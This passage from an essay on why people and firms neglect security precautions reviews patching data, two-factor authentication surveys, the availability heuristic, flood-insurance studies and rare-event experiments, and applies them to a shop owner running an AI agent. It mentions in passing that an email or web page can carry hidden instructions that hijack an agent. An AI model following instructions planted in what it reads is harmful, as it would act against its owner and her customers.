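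This table seems to contradict Verizon's. Organizations left only 9% of the records open after a year, yet they "fully" fixed only 26% of listed flaws. The figures probably differ because Verizon counts a flaw as fully fixed only when an organization has dealt with it on every affected machine. A firm that patches a flaw on 95 of its 100 laptops has closed 95% of the records but has not fully fixed the flaw. Both numbers are useful, but the second matters more to an attacker, since one unpatched laptop can be enough to get in.

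### Is it inexperience, workload or choice?

Every flaw on CISA's list has already been used in a real attack, so organizations that are slow to patch these flaws can't be waiting for proof that an attack is possible. Many of them may never have been attacked through a particular flaw, which could still make patching it seem less urgent. But organizations also lacked that experience in 2024, so it doesn't readily explain why patching got worse in 2025.

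Workload explains the change better than a loss of interest in patching. The number of records in Qualys's data rose by 78% in a year, from 296 million to 527 million. Organizations closed 68% more records than the year before but still fell behind. For the records they eventually closed, the median time from detection to fix was nine days in both years.

In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, written for Qualys, Abbasi reports that Verizon's analysts wondered whether the data showed a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on what any process that depends on human approval can achieve. In each of the four years, roughly 60% of vulnerability records were still open a week after detection, despite better tools. Qualys has a commercial interest in this idea because it sells the automation it recommends. Firms may also have connected more of their neglected machines to Qualys's scanners, in which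 case the workload may have grown less than the records suggest. And the steady first-week figure may reflect a schedule that firms chose. DSIT found that 34% of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days, which would allow them to leave a flaw open after a week.

The number of flaws can't explain Rescorla's results either. The administrators he studied had one flaw to fix, with a patch available from the start, and 60% of the servers were still vulnerable four weeks later. Workload may explain why organizations did worse in 2025 than in 2024, but not why so many machines go unpatched in an ordinary year.

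Selective patching is another possibility. Qualys estimates that fewer than 1% of about 48,000 flaws, or fewer than 480, pose a real risk because attackers have a working way to exploit them. A firm that tried to patch everything would spend most of its effort on flaws that no attacker ever uses, so it is sensible to ignore the great majority of them, as long as the firm patches the dangerous ones.

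This argument is much weaker for CISA's list, which is limited to flaws that attackers use. Choosing which of these to patch first may still be reasonable. The list had more than 1,500 entries in February 2026, and CyberScoop reports that attackers had exploited 65% of them in the previous year, so about a third had no recorded use in that time. A listed flaw is also less urgent on a machine that nobody can reach from the internet than on a public website. Verizon's and Qualys's totals don't show how many unpatched machines were unreachable from the internet, so we can't tell from them how much of the delay was a mistake.

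VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* cites a Google report in which the mean time to exploit a flaw is minus seven days, meaning that attackers often start before a patch exists. Updating therefore removes less of the risk, and an owner who installs every update on the day it appears still needs general protection such as narrow permissions.

Aggregate records can't separate these motives, but laboratory studies of updating can, because the experimenter sets both the danger and the amount of work. The records best explain delays caused by a backlog, which is where Qualys's customers differ most from the non-specialist builder. Those customers include most of the world's hundred largest companies, which have thousands of machines and staff whose job is to patch them. The shop owner has one agent program and perhaps two computers, so she may be short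 of time, but she doesn't have an enterprise's backlog. If she hasn't updated the agent since spring, the 527 million records are little help in explaining why.

### How many firms use two-factor authentication

Two-factor authentication is a useful comparison to patching because, once it is set up, newly discovered flaws don't add to the work. An overloaded patching team therefore doesn't explain why a firm lacks two-factor authentication.

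In DSIT's survey, the share of UK businesses that required two-factor authentication for at least one network or application rose from 40% to 47% in a year. Among micro businesses, which have one to nine employees and are the group closest to the shop owner, it rose from 35% to 43%. The figure was 79% for medium-sized businesses and 90% for large ones.

Lack of concern explains only part of this. In the same survey, 72% of businesses described cyber security as a high priority for senior management. Only 47% required two-factor authentication, so at least 25% called security a high priority but didn't require it. Some may have had good reasons, or other protection. Others couldn't use it where they wanted to. An interviewee at a medium-sized wholesale or retail firm said its new customer-records software didn't support two-factor authentication. The firm adopted the software even though the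 interviewee had pointed this out beforehand.

The increase over the year is encouraging for anyone who hopes that people will act before an attack, because something other than a rise in attacks seems to have caused it. The share of businesses that identified a breach or attack was 43% in both years. Interviewees mentioned news of attacks on large retailers. Some said that clients or insurers expected them to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate. Only 5% of businesses held it, up from 3%, so it can't account for much of the increase. Outside help may have mattered more. The share of micro businesses with an external security provider rose from 39% to 44%, and a provider may switch on two-factor authentication for a client who wouldn't have done it alone, much as Verio patched its customers' servers. DSIT didn't test any of these explanations.

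Other sources give very different numbers. Verizon, using data from contributors around the world, looked at suppliers whose cloud accounts had missing or badly configured two-factor authentication. Only 23% of the suppliers fixed all of these problems, although as a group they fixed half of them within a month.

DSIT and Verizon measured different things, so their figures don't show that British firms are twice as careful as everybody else. DSIT asked a random sample of businesses whether they had any requirement for two-factor authentication, so a firm that requires it for email but not for its payment system counts as a yes. Verizon began with organizations that already had a known gap and counted only those that closed every gap. The same firm could be a success in one study and a failure in the other. DSIT also relied on firms' own reports.

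Surveys of workers can differ from surveys of firms even when both are accurate. A town might have 99 businesses with five workers each and one with 500. If the large firm and 43% of the small ones require two-factor authentication, then 44% of the town's firms require it, but those firms employ 72% of its workers. A newspaper could report either number as "uptake", though neither measures whether people use it on every account that matters. None of these figures covers the keys that agents use to log in to other services, since a program can't type in a code from a phone. The British figures also leave out sole traders, so if the shop owner works alone, they don't cover firms like hers.

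### Why protected firms can look less safe

The British survey shows why comparing breaches at firms with and without two-factor authentication can be a badly misleading test of how well it works.

| Size of business | Required two-factor authentication | Identified a breach or attack in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Micro (1–9 employees) | 43% | 42% |
| Medium (50–249) | 79% | 65% |
| Large (250 or more) | 90% | 69% |

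Firm size is a more obvious explanation for the link between two-factor authentication and breaches than any harm from the authentication itself. Large firms have more staff for attackers to target, more to steal and more money for protection, and they may also notice more of the attacks.

Comparing only firms of the same size would remove much of that problem, but timing would still distort the comparison. Many firms add protection because they have just been attacked. DSIT found that 61% of businesses that identified a breach or attack did something afterward to prevent another. The survey covers attacks over the past twelve months but only the safeguards in place on the day of the interview. A firm that was breached in March and turned on two-factor authentication in April will therefore appear in December as a protected firm that suffered a breach.

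An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Take 1,000 identical firms, none of which has two-factor authentication in January. During the year 200 of them suffer a breach, and half of those turn it on afterward. Of the 800 that escape, a tenth turn it on in December. A survey on New Year's Eve would find this:

| | Firms | Breached during the year | Share breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| With two-factor authentication | 180 | 100 | 56% |
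| Without it | 820 | 100 | 12% |

No firm had two-factor authentication when its breach occurred, so two-factor authentication can't have caused or prevented any of these breaches, even though firms that have it seem more than four times as likely to suffer one.

Researchers can make sure the safeguard came before any breach they count by recording which firms have it now and counting breaches over the following year. If two-factor authentication halved a 20% risk, about 18 of the 180 protected firms and 164 of the 820 others would suffer a breach in the second year, and the comparison would show the safeguard's true effect. But real firms differ, and one that attackers have already picked out may remain a more attractive target, so researchers would still have to compare firms of similar size, business and exposure. A trial that gave the safeguard to some firms at random would address these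 differences, and so can a rule that makes it compulsory from a known date.

The same confusion affects uptake figures. If 43% of businesses identify a breach or attack in a year and 61% of those then take some action, about 26% of all businesses change something after an incident that year. The most common changes, in 31% of cases, involved staff or training, so most of these firms probably didn't add two-factor authentication. But some did, and others will have added it after an attack in an earlier year. The 47% therefore includes firms that added it after an attack as well as firms that acted in advance. To separate them, DSIT would have to ask each firm when it first required two-factor authentication and when it first noticed an attack.

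## Judging danger by the examples that come to mind

Records of patches and logins can show when people act, but not how likely they think an attack is. If asked how likely an attack was, the shop owner would probably try to recall attacks she had heard about, and if few came to mind, she would say it was unlikely.

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) gave the name "availability heuristic" to the shortcut of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It often works because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when an event is memorable for some other reason, or when a common event leaves nothing to remember.

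In one of their experiments, people listened to a recorded list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while in others the men were the famous ones. One group wrote down the names they remembered, and the average person listed about 12 of the famous people but only about eight of the others. A separate group of 99 people judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

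Money at stake may not correct such errors. In another experiment, 105 of 152 people thought that at least three of five consonants, including K and R, appeared more often as the first letter of a word than as the third. All five appear more often as the third. Tversky and Kahneman found the same bias when they paid people for accuracy.

These experiments were about names and letters, and applying their results to danger was partly speculative. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge a seemingly unique event by trying to imagine a story that leads to it, and consider it very unlikely if they can't. This would extend the theory to attacks that are new to everyone. The shop owner can easily picture a burglar, but probably not an email containing instructions that her software will follow. Tversky and Kahneman also suspected that people in a conflict underestimate their opponents' imagination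 because their own plans come to mind more easily. If so, a builder who has blocked last year's trick may expect attackers to keep trying it.

### Ease of recall and number of examples

People in the experiment with famous names may have judged by how easily the names came to mind or by how many they recalled, since famous names were both easier to recall and recalled in greater numbers. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tried to separate the two explanations. They asked 40 students to describe six or twelve occasions when they had been either assertive or unassertive. Describing six was fairly easy, but describing twelve was hard. The students then rated their own assertiveness on a ten-point scale.

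| Occasions described | Average rating after assertive examples | Average rating after unassertive examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

The students who described twelve occasions when they had been assertive felt less assertive than those who described six, presumably because the struggle to find twelve suggested that such occasions were rare. The pattern was only marginally significant (p < 0.071), but it appeared again among 158 students (p < 0.02). In a third experiment, some participants heard distracting music while they tried to remember. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) report that these people judged their assertiveness by the number of occasions they recalled instead. They could blame the music for their difficulty, so they no longer treated it as evidence about themselves.

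Later researchers have had mixed success with this effect. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined the results of 142 papers. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), they found a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, even after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. The same article describes a project that repeated twelve experiments in a large national sample, and only the assertiveness study failed to replicate. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* also failed to reproduce the effect, with 661 participants. Those two direct tests deserve more weight than many small studies, so the feeling of ease probably has little influence of its own. The broader claim, that memorable examples distort people's sense of how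 common something is, doesn't depend on that feeling.

The difference would matter to anyone who teaches builders about security. Suppose a course asks the shop owner to list ten ways someone could attack her agent. If she judges danger by how many attacks she can list, ten will worry her more than three. If she judges by how easily they come to mind, she may get stuck after four and conclude that attacks must be rare. Asking for two or three would avoid the problem whichever way she judges.

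### Optimism and ignorance

Two other explanations are easy to confuse with availability. One is optimism bias, which the psychologist Neil Weinstein described in 1980. It is the belief that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to other people. The other is ignorance, where the builder has never heard of the attack.

| Explanation | What the shop owner would believe | Evidence for it |
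|---|---|---|
| Availability | Attacks on agents are rare everywhere | Her estimate for all shops rises after she hears about a memorable case |
| Optimism bias | Attacks happen to other shops, but are less likely to happen to hers | Her estimate for similar shops is higher than her estimate for her own |
| Ignorance | Nothing, because she doesn't know that an email can carry hidden instructions | She can't describe the attack, and a plain explanation is enough to change her plans |

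A researcher could ask the shop owner to describe how someone might attack her agent, then ask how many of 100 similar shops will suffer a successful attack next year and how likely her own shop is to be one of them. If she says ten shops in 100 but gives her own a 1% chance, she may be optimistic about her own shop. If she says one shop in 100 and gives her own the same 1% chance, she may be judging from too few examples, or she may be right. To find out which, the researcher could give some owners a vivid story and others the same facts in plain form, and see whose estimates change.

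Owners who think their shops are safer than average may be right, because risk can be very unequal. If 90 of 100 shops have a 1% risk and the other ten have an 11% risk, the average is 2%, and 90 owners would be right. A researcher would need to know how each shop had set up its agent before calling its owner biased.

A memorable story might help people who underestimate a danger because they lack examples of it, but an optimist could believe the same story and still do nothing because it happened to someone else. The owners who asked at Anthropic's workshops whether a web page could hijack an agent knew of the attack, but we can't tell from their question whether they expected it to happen to them.

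### What homeowners do after a flood

Floods are useful for studying memory because the danger is old, the records are public and insurance sales show what people did. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) examined sales of flood insurance in American communities before and after large floods. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy it at a price set by the federal government, which doesn't charge a household more for having been flooded. A jump in sales after a flood is therefore unlikely to be a response to price.

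According to Gallagher's 2013 manuscript of the study, the number of insurance policies per person was 8% higher in the year of a flood than in the year before. The increase peaked at 9% the following year and then faded, and after nine years it was no longer statistically detectable. These increases are relative, so if 100 of a town's 1,000 households had insurance before a flood, about 109 would have it at the peak a year later, and the other 891 would still be uninsured.

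People also responded to floods they had only heard about. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, sales rose by about a third as much as in flooded communities, and the effect lasted six years. Local stations in markets with a large flood ran more than three times as many stories about floods as stations elsewhere. These dry communities are the study's closest match to the shop owner, who knows only of attacks on other people.

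Viewers didn't seem to consider how relevant the news was to them. Sales rose no more when the flooded place had a flood history similar to that of their own area, although such a flood should have been better evidence of their own risk. This fits the idea that they were reacting to the example itself. But sales also rose about as much after less costly floods as after costly ones, whereas a simple theory of vividness would predict a bigger reaction to worse disasters.

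Gallagher prefers to explain the pattern as learning with a short memory. In his model, people estimate the yearly chance of a flood from past years but give old years less weight. Leaving out the belief they start with, the estimate is

Σ yₛδ^(t−s) / Σ δ^(t−s)

Here yₛ is 1 if there was a flood in year s and 0 if there wasn't, t is the current year, and δ is the share of its weight that a past year keeps each year. If δ is 1, people weigh all years equally, so with 50 years of records a new flood adds two percentage points to the estimate, most of which remains ten years later. If δ is 0.8, the flood adds 20 points at once, but only 6.6 remain after five years and 2.7 after nine. Gallagher found that a model with equal weights couldn't match both the size of the jump in sales and the speed of the decline.

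Availability may explain the short memory, and Gallagher says it fits the data. People moving house may also explain it, because if newcomers know only about the years they have lived in a town, sales will fall back even if nobody forgets. His evidence on this is mixed. Sales declined faster in communities with growing populations, but they didn't jump more in counties with many new arrivals.

Turnover could matter even more among people who build agents, though this is an inference. Someone who built her first agent this autumn may never have seen the March reports of exposed OpenClaw control panels. Because many builders are new, the group could know little about past incidents even if no one forgot any.

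It is also unclear whether the people who bought the extra insurance were correcting an earlier mistake or making a new one. Most homeowners paid 30% to 40% more than the expected damage, and Gallagher thinks some may have overreacted.

### A hurricane, a wildfire and a computer virus

McGuire (2004), in *Investment Decisions*, an undergraduate paper, collected three cases in which spending on protection rose after a disaster.

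| Disaster | Damage | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | More than $25 billion, with over 25,000 homes destroyed | Florida adopted stricter building codes, and its ten largest hurricane insurers raised their rates by an average of 137% |
| Aspen wildfire, Arizona, 2003 | 335 homes and businesses destroyed | The federal government raised firefighting funds by 55% after that summer's fires, and local governments required fire-resistant roofs and walls |
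| SoBig.F email virus, August 2003 | About $7 billion | Spending on security software grew by an estimated 9.6% in 2003 |

McGuire's cases are weaker evidence than Gallagher's because they have no comparison groups. Most of the changes after the hurricane and the fire also came from governments and insurers. The insurers had just learned that their loss estimates were far too low, which gave them a good reason to raise prices regardless of what anyone remembered. SoBig.F, which spread through email attachments, is the case closest to agents. But forecasters expected spending on antivirus software to grow by another 10.2% in 2004, so growth of 9.6% may have been normal for the time.

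McGuire also analyzed a game in which about 200 students protected imaginary houses from hurricanes. She expected players to buy more protection after a loss, but they didn't. When she examined 40 players separately, a loss was followed by a statistically significant increase in protection for one and a decrease for four. But the game was a poor test, because players couldn't reduce their protection until a storm came, and some had already bought the maximum. The instructions also gave them the relative odds of a storm in each place, so they had less need to rely on memory.

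### What computer users and small firms say

There is little direct evidence from computer security. In *The Role of Heuristics in Information Security Decision Making*, Fard Bahreini, Cenfetelli and Cavusoglu interviewed 27 people about how they made security decisions. Their abstract lists availability among the most common shortcuts and gives "recent events" as an example. The study's judges counted 12 of the 27 people as using it, but nine of those twelve uses were about passwords. People reused a template because it was easy to remember. That choice was about convenience, so it is weak evidence of how likely they thought an attack was.

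The most common shortcut in those interviews, used by 15 people, was to rely on someone with more expertise, often a father, brother or partner who worked with computers. If builders do the same, their judgment of danger may depend on the examples their adviser remembers. For example, a shop owner whose brother set up her agent may have no opinion of her own about the danger.

Microsoft's *New research* is about firms, though they are larger than most shops. Microsoft sponsored the survey, which took place in September 2024, and reported the results for American and British businesses with 25 to 299 employees. Between 26% and 44% held each of these beliefs:

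- "We've never been attacked, so we're probably safe"
- Hackers wouldn't bother with a firm as small as theirs
- A firm that has suffered one attack is unlikely to suffer another

Someone may agree with the first statement because they can't think of an attack, as the availability account predicts, or because they have concluded it from years of experience. Agreeing with the second is closest to optimism bias, but it could also be an honest mistake about how attackers work. The Slapper worm, for example, spread at random, regardless of its victims' size.

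The third belief is a problem for the availability account, which predicts that a firm that has just been attacked will think another attack more likely because it has a fresh example. At least 26% of respondents believed the opposite. Some may have fixed the weakness and been right to feel safer, while others may have wrongly thought a second attack was unlikely just because they had already had one. Microsoft sells security products to firms of this size and advertises them at the end of the report, so it benefits from making their attitudes look careless. The survey also didn't test whether firms with these beliefs had fewer safeguards.

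### Too much protection against famous attacks

If people judge danger by the examples that come to mind, we would expect them to neglect obscure attacks and worry too much about famous ones. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study in which Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how common various causes of death were. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought murder was more common than suicide, though suicide was twice as common. An obvious explanation is that murders get more attention, but the comparison alone can't prove it.

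The shop owner might make the same kind of error. After a month of headlines about ransomware, she might spend a weekend making extra backups and leave her agent free to email the customer list to anyone. She would be putting too much effort into one danger and too little into another, and neither mistake would show in her total effort. So the availability heuristic can explain a general shortage of protection only if most of the dangers that matter are obscure. That may be true of agents now, but it will become less true as attacks on them make the news.

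News also doesn't always change what people do. Organizations of every type and size told DSIT's interviewers that reports of large attacks had influenced their discussions of security. Yet only 19% of businesses ran staff training or awareness sessions, the same share as the year before. Among firms with 10 to 49 employees, the share that had assessed their security risks fell from 48% to 41%. Two-factor authentication did become more common among the smallest firms.

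Money may be part of the reason. One small health and social care business told the interviewers that it could not spend £18,000 on new computers because of economic pressure. The survey also has no comparison group that missed the headlines, so training might have declined without the news. But concern alone was evidently not enough to increase training.

Results like these expose a weakness in the theory, because one can call an attack memorable if firms act after it and not memorable enough if they don't. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this circularity in their experiment with names by having one group recall the names while another judged the numbers. A study of builders could likewise ask one group to name every attack on agents they could think of and a second group to estimate how likely each attack was. The researchers would then check which safeguards the second group had switched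 on. If availability matters, the attacks that the first group named most often should be the ones that the second group overestimated and guarded against.

### When people know the odds

Experience can also change what people do without changing how likely they think a disaster is. In *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions?*, Cai and Song (2015) played insurance games with farmers, which raised real purchases of weather insurance by 46%. They attributed the increase to the experience farmers gained in the game. They found that a change in perceived probability didn't explain it, although an availability account would predict that the farmers had come to see disasters as more likely. Telling farmers the actual probability of a disaster also raised purchases, and when farmers received both treatments, this information had a larger effect than the disasters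 they had experienced in the game.

Experts can be biased even when they know the odds. In *Biases in Security Risk Management* (2021), de Wit, Pieters and colleagues gave 69 security professionals in the Netherlands a set of choices that Kahneman and Tversky had given to lay people in 1979. One choice was between €3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of €4,000, which is worth €3,200 on average. Among the professionals, 75% chose the certain sum, compared with 80% of the original participants. The two groups' answers differed significantly on only three of the thirteen problems, and even on those, most people in both groups chose the same option.

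This study tested how people choose between known risks. It didn't test availability, because the participants had no need to search their memories. The results do suggest that security training wouldn't remove every bias in a non-specialist builder. But the professionals were a convenience sample, and some of their biases were weaker when the questions were about preventing security incidents instead of winning money.

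One of the thirteen choices closely resembles the decision to buy a cheap safeguard. Participants could lose €5 for certain or take a 0.1% chance of losing €5,000. Both options cost €5 on average, and 68% of the professionals and 83% of the original participants chose to give up the €5. When people know the odds, most will pay a little to avoid a rare but serious loss. Nobody can give the shop owner a figure like 0.1%, so all she has to go on is a year in which, as far as she could tell, nothing went wrong.

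## How uneventful experience teaches people to drop precautions

A year without an attack is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, but people often act as if it were strong. Psychologists distinguish decisions from description, in which people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as they do after reading the leaflet in a medicine packet, from decisions from experience, in which people know only what has happened to them. The shop owner decides from experience each time she considers whether a safeguard is still worth the trouble.

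### The same gamble, read about or tried out

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion, an Israeli university, choices between two gambles. Half read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons and no odds. Each press drew one random outcome from that button's gamble, and students could press as often as they liked without winning or losing anything. When they felt confident, they chose one gamble to play for real money, at 2 cents a point. For each pair of gambles, 25 students from each group made a choice.

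| Option with the better average | Other option | Readers who chose the better option | Samplers who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
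| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The problem most like deciding whether to buy a safeguard offered a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly smaller than the risky option's average loss of 3.2 points. Most people who read the odds chose the certain loss, but most who learned them by sampling outcomes took the risk.

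Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and only the difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. Samplers chose as if rare events were less likely than they were, while readers chose as if they were more likely. The samplers' bias could help them, as in the first row, where the rare event was winning nothing and people who gave it little weight picked the better gamble.

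One of the two causes Hertwig and colleagues tested was that people draw small samples. The typical student pressed the buttons only 15 times, or about seven times per button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Larger samples also tend to mislead. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from that gamble, they will see the loss twice on average, but about 392 will see it once or never and about 323 will see it more than twice, so more people will underestimate the danger than overestimate it. In the experiment, 78% of samplers saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem that resembles a safeguard, all 12 students who saw fewer losses than the probability implied took the risk, compared with six of the other 13.

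Those 12 students may have reasoned perfectly well from what they saw. Their mistake, if they made one, was to stop pressing too soon.

The other cause was recency, the tendency to give recent outcomes more weight. The researchers split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half and predicted the final choice from the average payoffs in each. Payoffs from the later half predicted 75% of choices correctly, and those from the earlier half predicted 59%. Rare events are less likely to have happened recently, so people who rely on recent outcomes will neglect them even after long experience.

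Later work suggests that people rely on small samples of their past experience rather than steadily forgetting it. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* describes a series of contests to predict people's choices. Models in which each new outcome slightly raises or lowers an option's value did poorly. The best models assumed that people remember many past experiences but base each choice on only a few of them. If so, a builder who suffered an attack three years ago may remember it well and still make most decisions without thinking of it.

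Applying these results to builders is an inference. The rarest event in the experiment had a probability of 2.5%, and the students could sample without risk. The shop owner can sample only by running her agent, so a bad outcome does real harm.

### What a quiet year should teach

Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each week of succeeding against a builder's agent, which is a far greater danger than the 2% a year in the earlier example of the shop. The chance of 52 quiet weeks in a row is

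0.99^52 ≈ 0.59

so about 59% of the builders who face this risk will get through the year without an attack. At 2% a year, 98% will. A quiet year is therefore the most common experience in both cases, although one danger is many times greater than the other.

A careful reasoner can calculate how much a year without attacks should lower her estimate of the risk. Suppose she starts with a 1% chance of an attack each week, and holds that estimate about as firmly as if she had watched 100 weeks and seen an attack in one of them. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(1, 99), which has an average of 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Each quiet week adds one to the second number, so after a year her belief is Beta(1, 151) and her estimate is 1/152, or about 0.66%. She should now expect an attack roughly every three years instead of every two, so a safeguard that was clearly worth having at the start of the year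 is probably still worth having.

She could reasonably lower her estimate much further if it was only a loose guess. If her 1% carried only as much weight as ten weeks of observation, her belief would be Beta(0.1, 9.9), and a quiet year would lower the estimate to about 0.16%. Nobody has good figures for attacks on agents, so many builders should hold their first guesses loosely. A builder who worries much less after a quiet year isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

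But both calculations assume that she would have noticed any attack. If she would notice only half of attacks, the firmer estimate should fall to about 0.8%, and if she would notice none, it shouldn't fall at all.

The calculations also assume that attackers don't change. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) model attackers who face a large initial cost to develop an exploit for a flaw, and show that this cost leads them to delay. A flaw can therefore go unused for some time and then become dangerous once someone develops an exploit. If attackers of agents behave the same way, the owner's quiet year may reflect attackers' costs more than the security of her setup.

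### Fearing an attack and still taking the risk

Telling builders the true odds of an attack may not persuade them to keep their safeguards, because people can overestimate a danger and still take the risk. Barron and Yechiam (2009) found this in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*. They asked 24 students to choose between two unmarked buttons 100 times. One button always took away 3 points. The other took away 20 points 15% of the time and nothing otherwise, so the average loss was the same. After each choice, the students saw the result for both buttons. In the last 50 rounds, they also estimated the chance that the risky button would take away 20 points next time.

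The students' average estimate of the risk was 27%. If that had been right, the risky button would have lost them 5.4 points on average, almost twice as many as the safe one. Yet they pressed it in 80% of those rounds. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated the risk and favored the risky button. The two buttons lost the same number of points on average, so choosing the risky one wasn't a mistake in itself, but it conflicted with the students' own estimates.

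Biased judgments and biased choices need different remedies. If a builder thinks attacks are rarer than they are, an accurate figure might help her. But she might estimate the rate correctly, or even too high, and still choose to leave her agent unprotected. Correcting an estimate that is too high could backfire. The students in this experiment, for example, would have worried less if someone had told them the true probability.

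Barron and Yechiam also found that beliefs and behavior moved in opposite directions outside the laboratory. In 2002 they questioned 85 Israeli students about a recent period of suicide bombings. One group rated how cautious they had been, and the other rated how likely they had thought an attack was. On a five-point scale, caution averaged 3.56 on the day after a fatal attack and 2.58 after a day without one. The perceived chance of another attack averaged 2.21 after a fatal attack and 3.52 after a day without one. The students answered from memory, and the two ratings came from different people, so this is weaker evidence than the button experiment.

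Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, repeated the button experiment with more participants and got the same overall results. In their view, people weren't contradicting themselves, because most participants believed that the losses followed a pattern they could predict. These participants pressed the safe button only when they thought a loss was due. They expected no loss in most rounds, so they mostly took the risk.

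The details support this explanation. In the two larger experiments, 77% of participants gave estimates that changed with the time since the last loss, and 83% took the risk less often when their own estimate was higher. Participants also remembered the number of losses fairly well, recalling about 15 on average when there had been 18. When the researchers paid people for accurate estimates as well as for good choices, their estimates became more accurate, but they also took the risk more often. This increase was clear in one experiment and less certain in the other.

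The two explanations suggest different lessons for a builder. If Szollosi and colleagues are right, the shop owner may accept that attacks happen and still feel sure that none will come today. She might benefit from learning that she can't predict when one will come. If people instead give rare events too little weight when they choose, that lesson would help less. In either case, a yearly probability may not help her much, because she decides each morning whether to take care that day.

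Describing the odds to people can still make rare events count for more in their choices, even when they already have some experience, according to Barron, Leider and Stack's *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, as cited in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (2016). This effect was stronger when people had little experience. A builder who hears about prompt injection in her first week may therefore take it more seriously than one who hears about it after a year without an attack.

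### Learning to postpone updates

Experiments can show whether people delay updates without good reason, which patching records can't. In *Update now or later*, Rajivan and colleagues (2020) put participants in a simulated work environment with a small risk of a large loss. Participants could buy a protective security update immediately at a high price or wait to get it free. The researchers designed the task so that updating immediately was the best choice, but participants learned from experience to delay. The price of the update and participants' general willingness to take risks both predicted how much they delayed.

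People learn to postpone updates because they usually save the effort and suffer no attack. Each delay then seems to have been a good decision, except when one occasionally leads to a large loss.

In *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures*, Aharonov-Majar, Rajivan and colleagues (2020) had people operate a simulated system for 20 periods of ten rounds each. Participants lost 100 points if security failed, and an update removed that risk. The update either always took 10 points, or took 10 at first and sometimes none after that. The best strategy was to update at the first opportunity.

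People updated less when the cost varied and when they had gained experience before choosing. When the cost varied, periods with free updates made people slower to learn the best strategy, and many behaved as if they planned to update when the cost fell and then forgot. A builder who intends to update her agent "when the shop is quiet" may also forget, though this is an inference. She could judge the danger correctly and still never install the update. The researchers suggest asking users to choose a default updating policy before they gain experience, and replacing free updates with automatic ones.

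Unlike the administrators in Rescorla's study, participants in these experiments had no reason to fear a faulty patch. The results therefore show that people delay even without a good reason, but they don't show that every real delay is a mistake. Participants also saw their failures, while a real owner may not.

### When carelessness usually pays

People also abandon precautions that they have paid for. Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021), in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, recall that in the late 1990s most buyers of new cars in Israel chose more expensive radios with a detachable front panel, which made theft less likely. They had to remove the panel every time they parked, and after two weeks most of them had stopped doing it.

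Plonsky and colleagues studied this kind of repeated choice in groups of four, whose members could endanger one another. Each player chose one option per round for 60 rounds. Players saw neutral labels, and the odds stayed on the screen throughout. Some groups had only the first two options below, and others had all three.

| Option | Usual result | Rare result | Average if nobody is reckless | Average if another player is reckless |
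|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | +1 | 2% chance of −60 | Doesn't apply | −0.22 |
| Responsible | 0 | 2% chance of −60, but only if another player is reckless | 0 | −1.20 |
| Use an app | +2 | 10% chance of −19, plus 2% chance of −60 if another player is reckless | −0.10 | −1.34 |

The reckless option averages −0.22 whatever the others do. In the groups with two options, players chose it 91% of the time, and more often as the game went on. Once one player is reckless, the others do better on average by being reckless too, so these choices aren't clear evidence that players neglected the rare loss.

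The app gives clearer evidence. It is always worse on average than the responsible option, but when it was available, players chose it 62% of the time and the reckless option only 16%. Most of them preferred what usually worked best, even though they could see the odds. The researchers acknowledge that players may also have just liked the largest prize. In a second experiment, with fewer rounds and more time to think, the app reduced reckless choices from 74% to 14%.

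The researchers then helped an Israeli nursing home apply the idea during the COVID-19 pandemic. Managers had repeatedly asked staff to use a contact-tracing app at work, but only about 19% did so on an average day. On the researchers' advice, the home let people with the app enter through a much shorter queue. Average daily use rose to about 74% and stayed high for the next four weeks. There was no comparison home, so something else may have contributed, but the change saved app users a few minutes each day without giving staff any new reason to fear infection.

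Approval prompts have the opposite effect. A builder who approves every email at first may therefore stop for the same reason drivers stopped removing their radio panels, although none of the participants in these studies were running an agent.

### Whether professional experience helps

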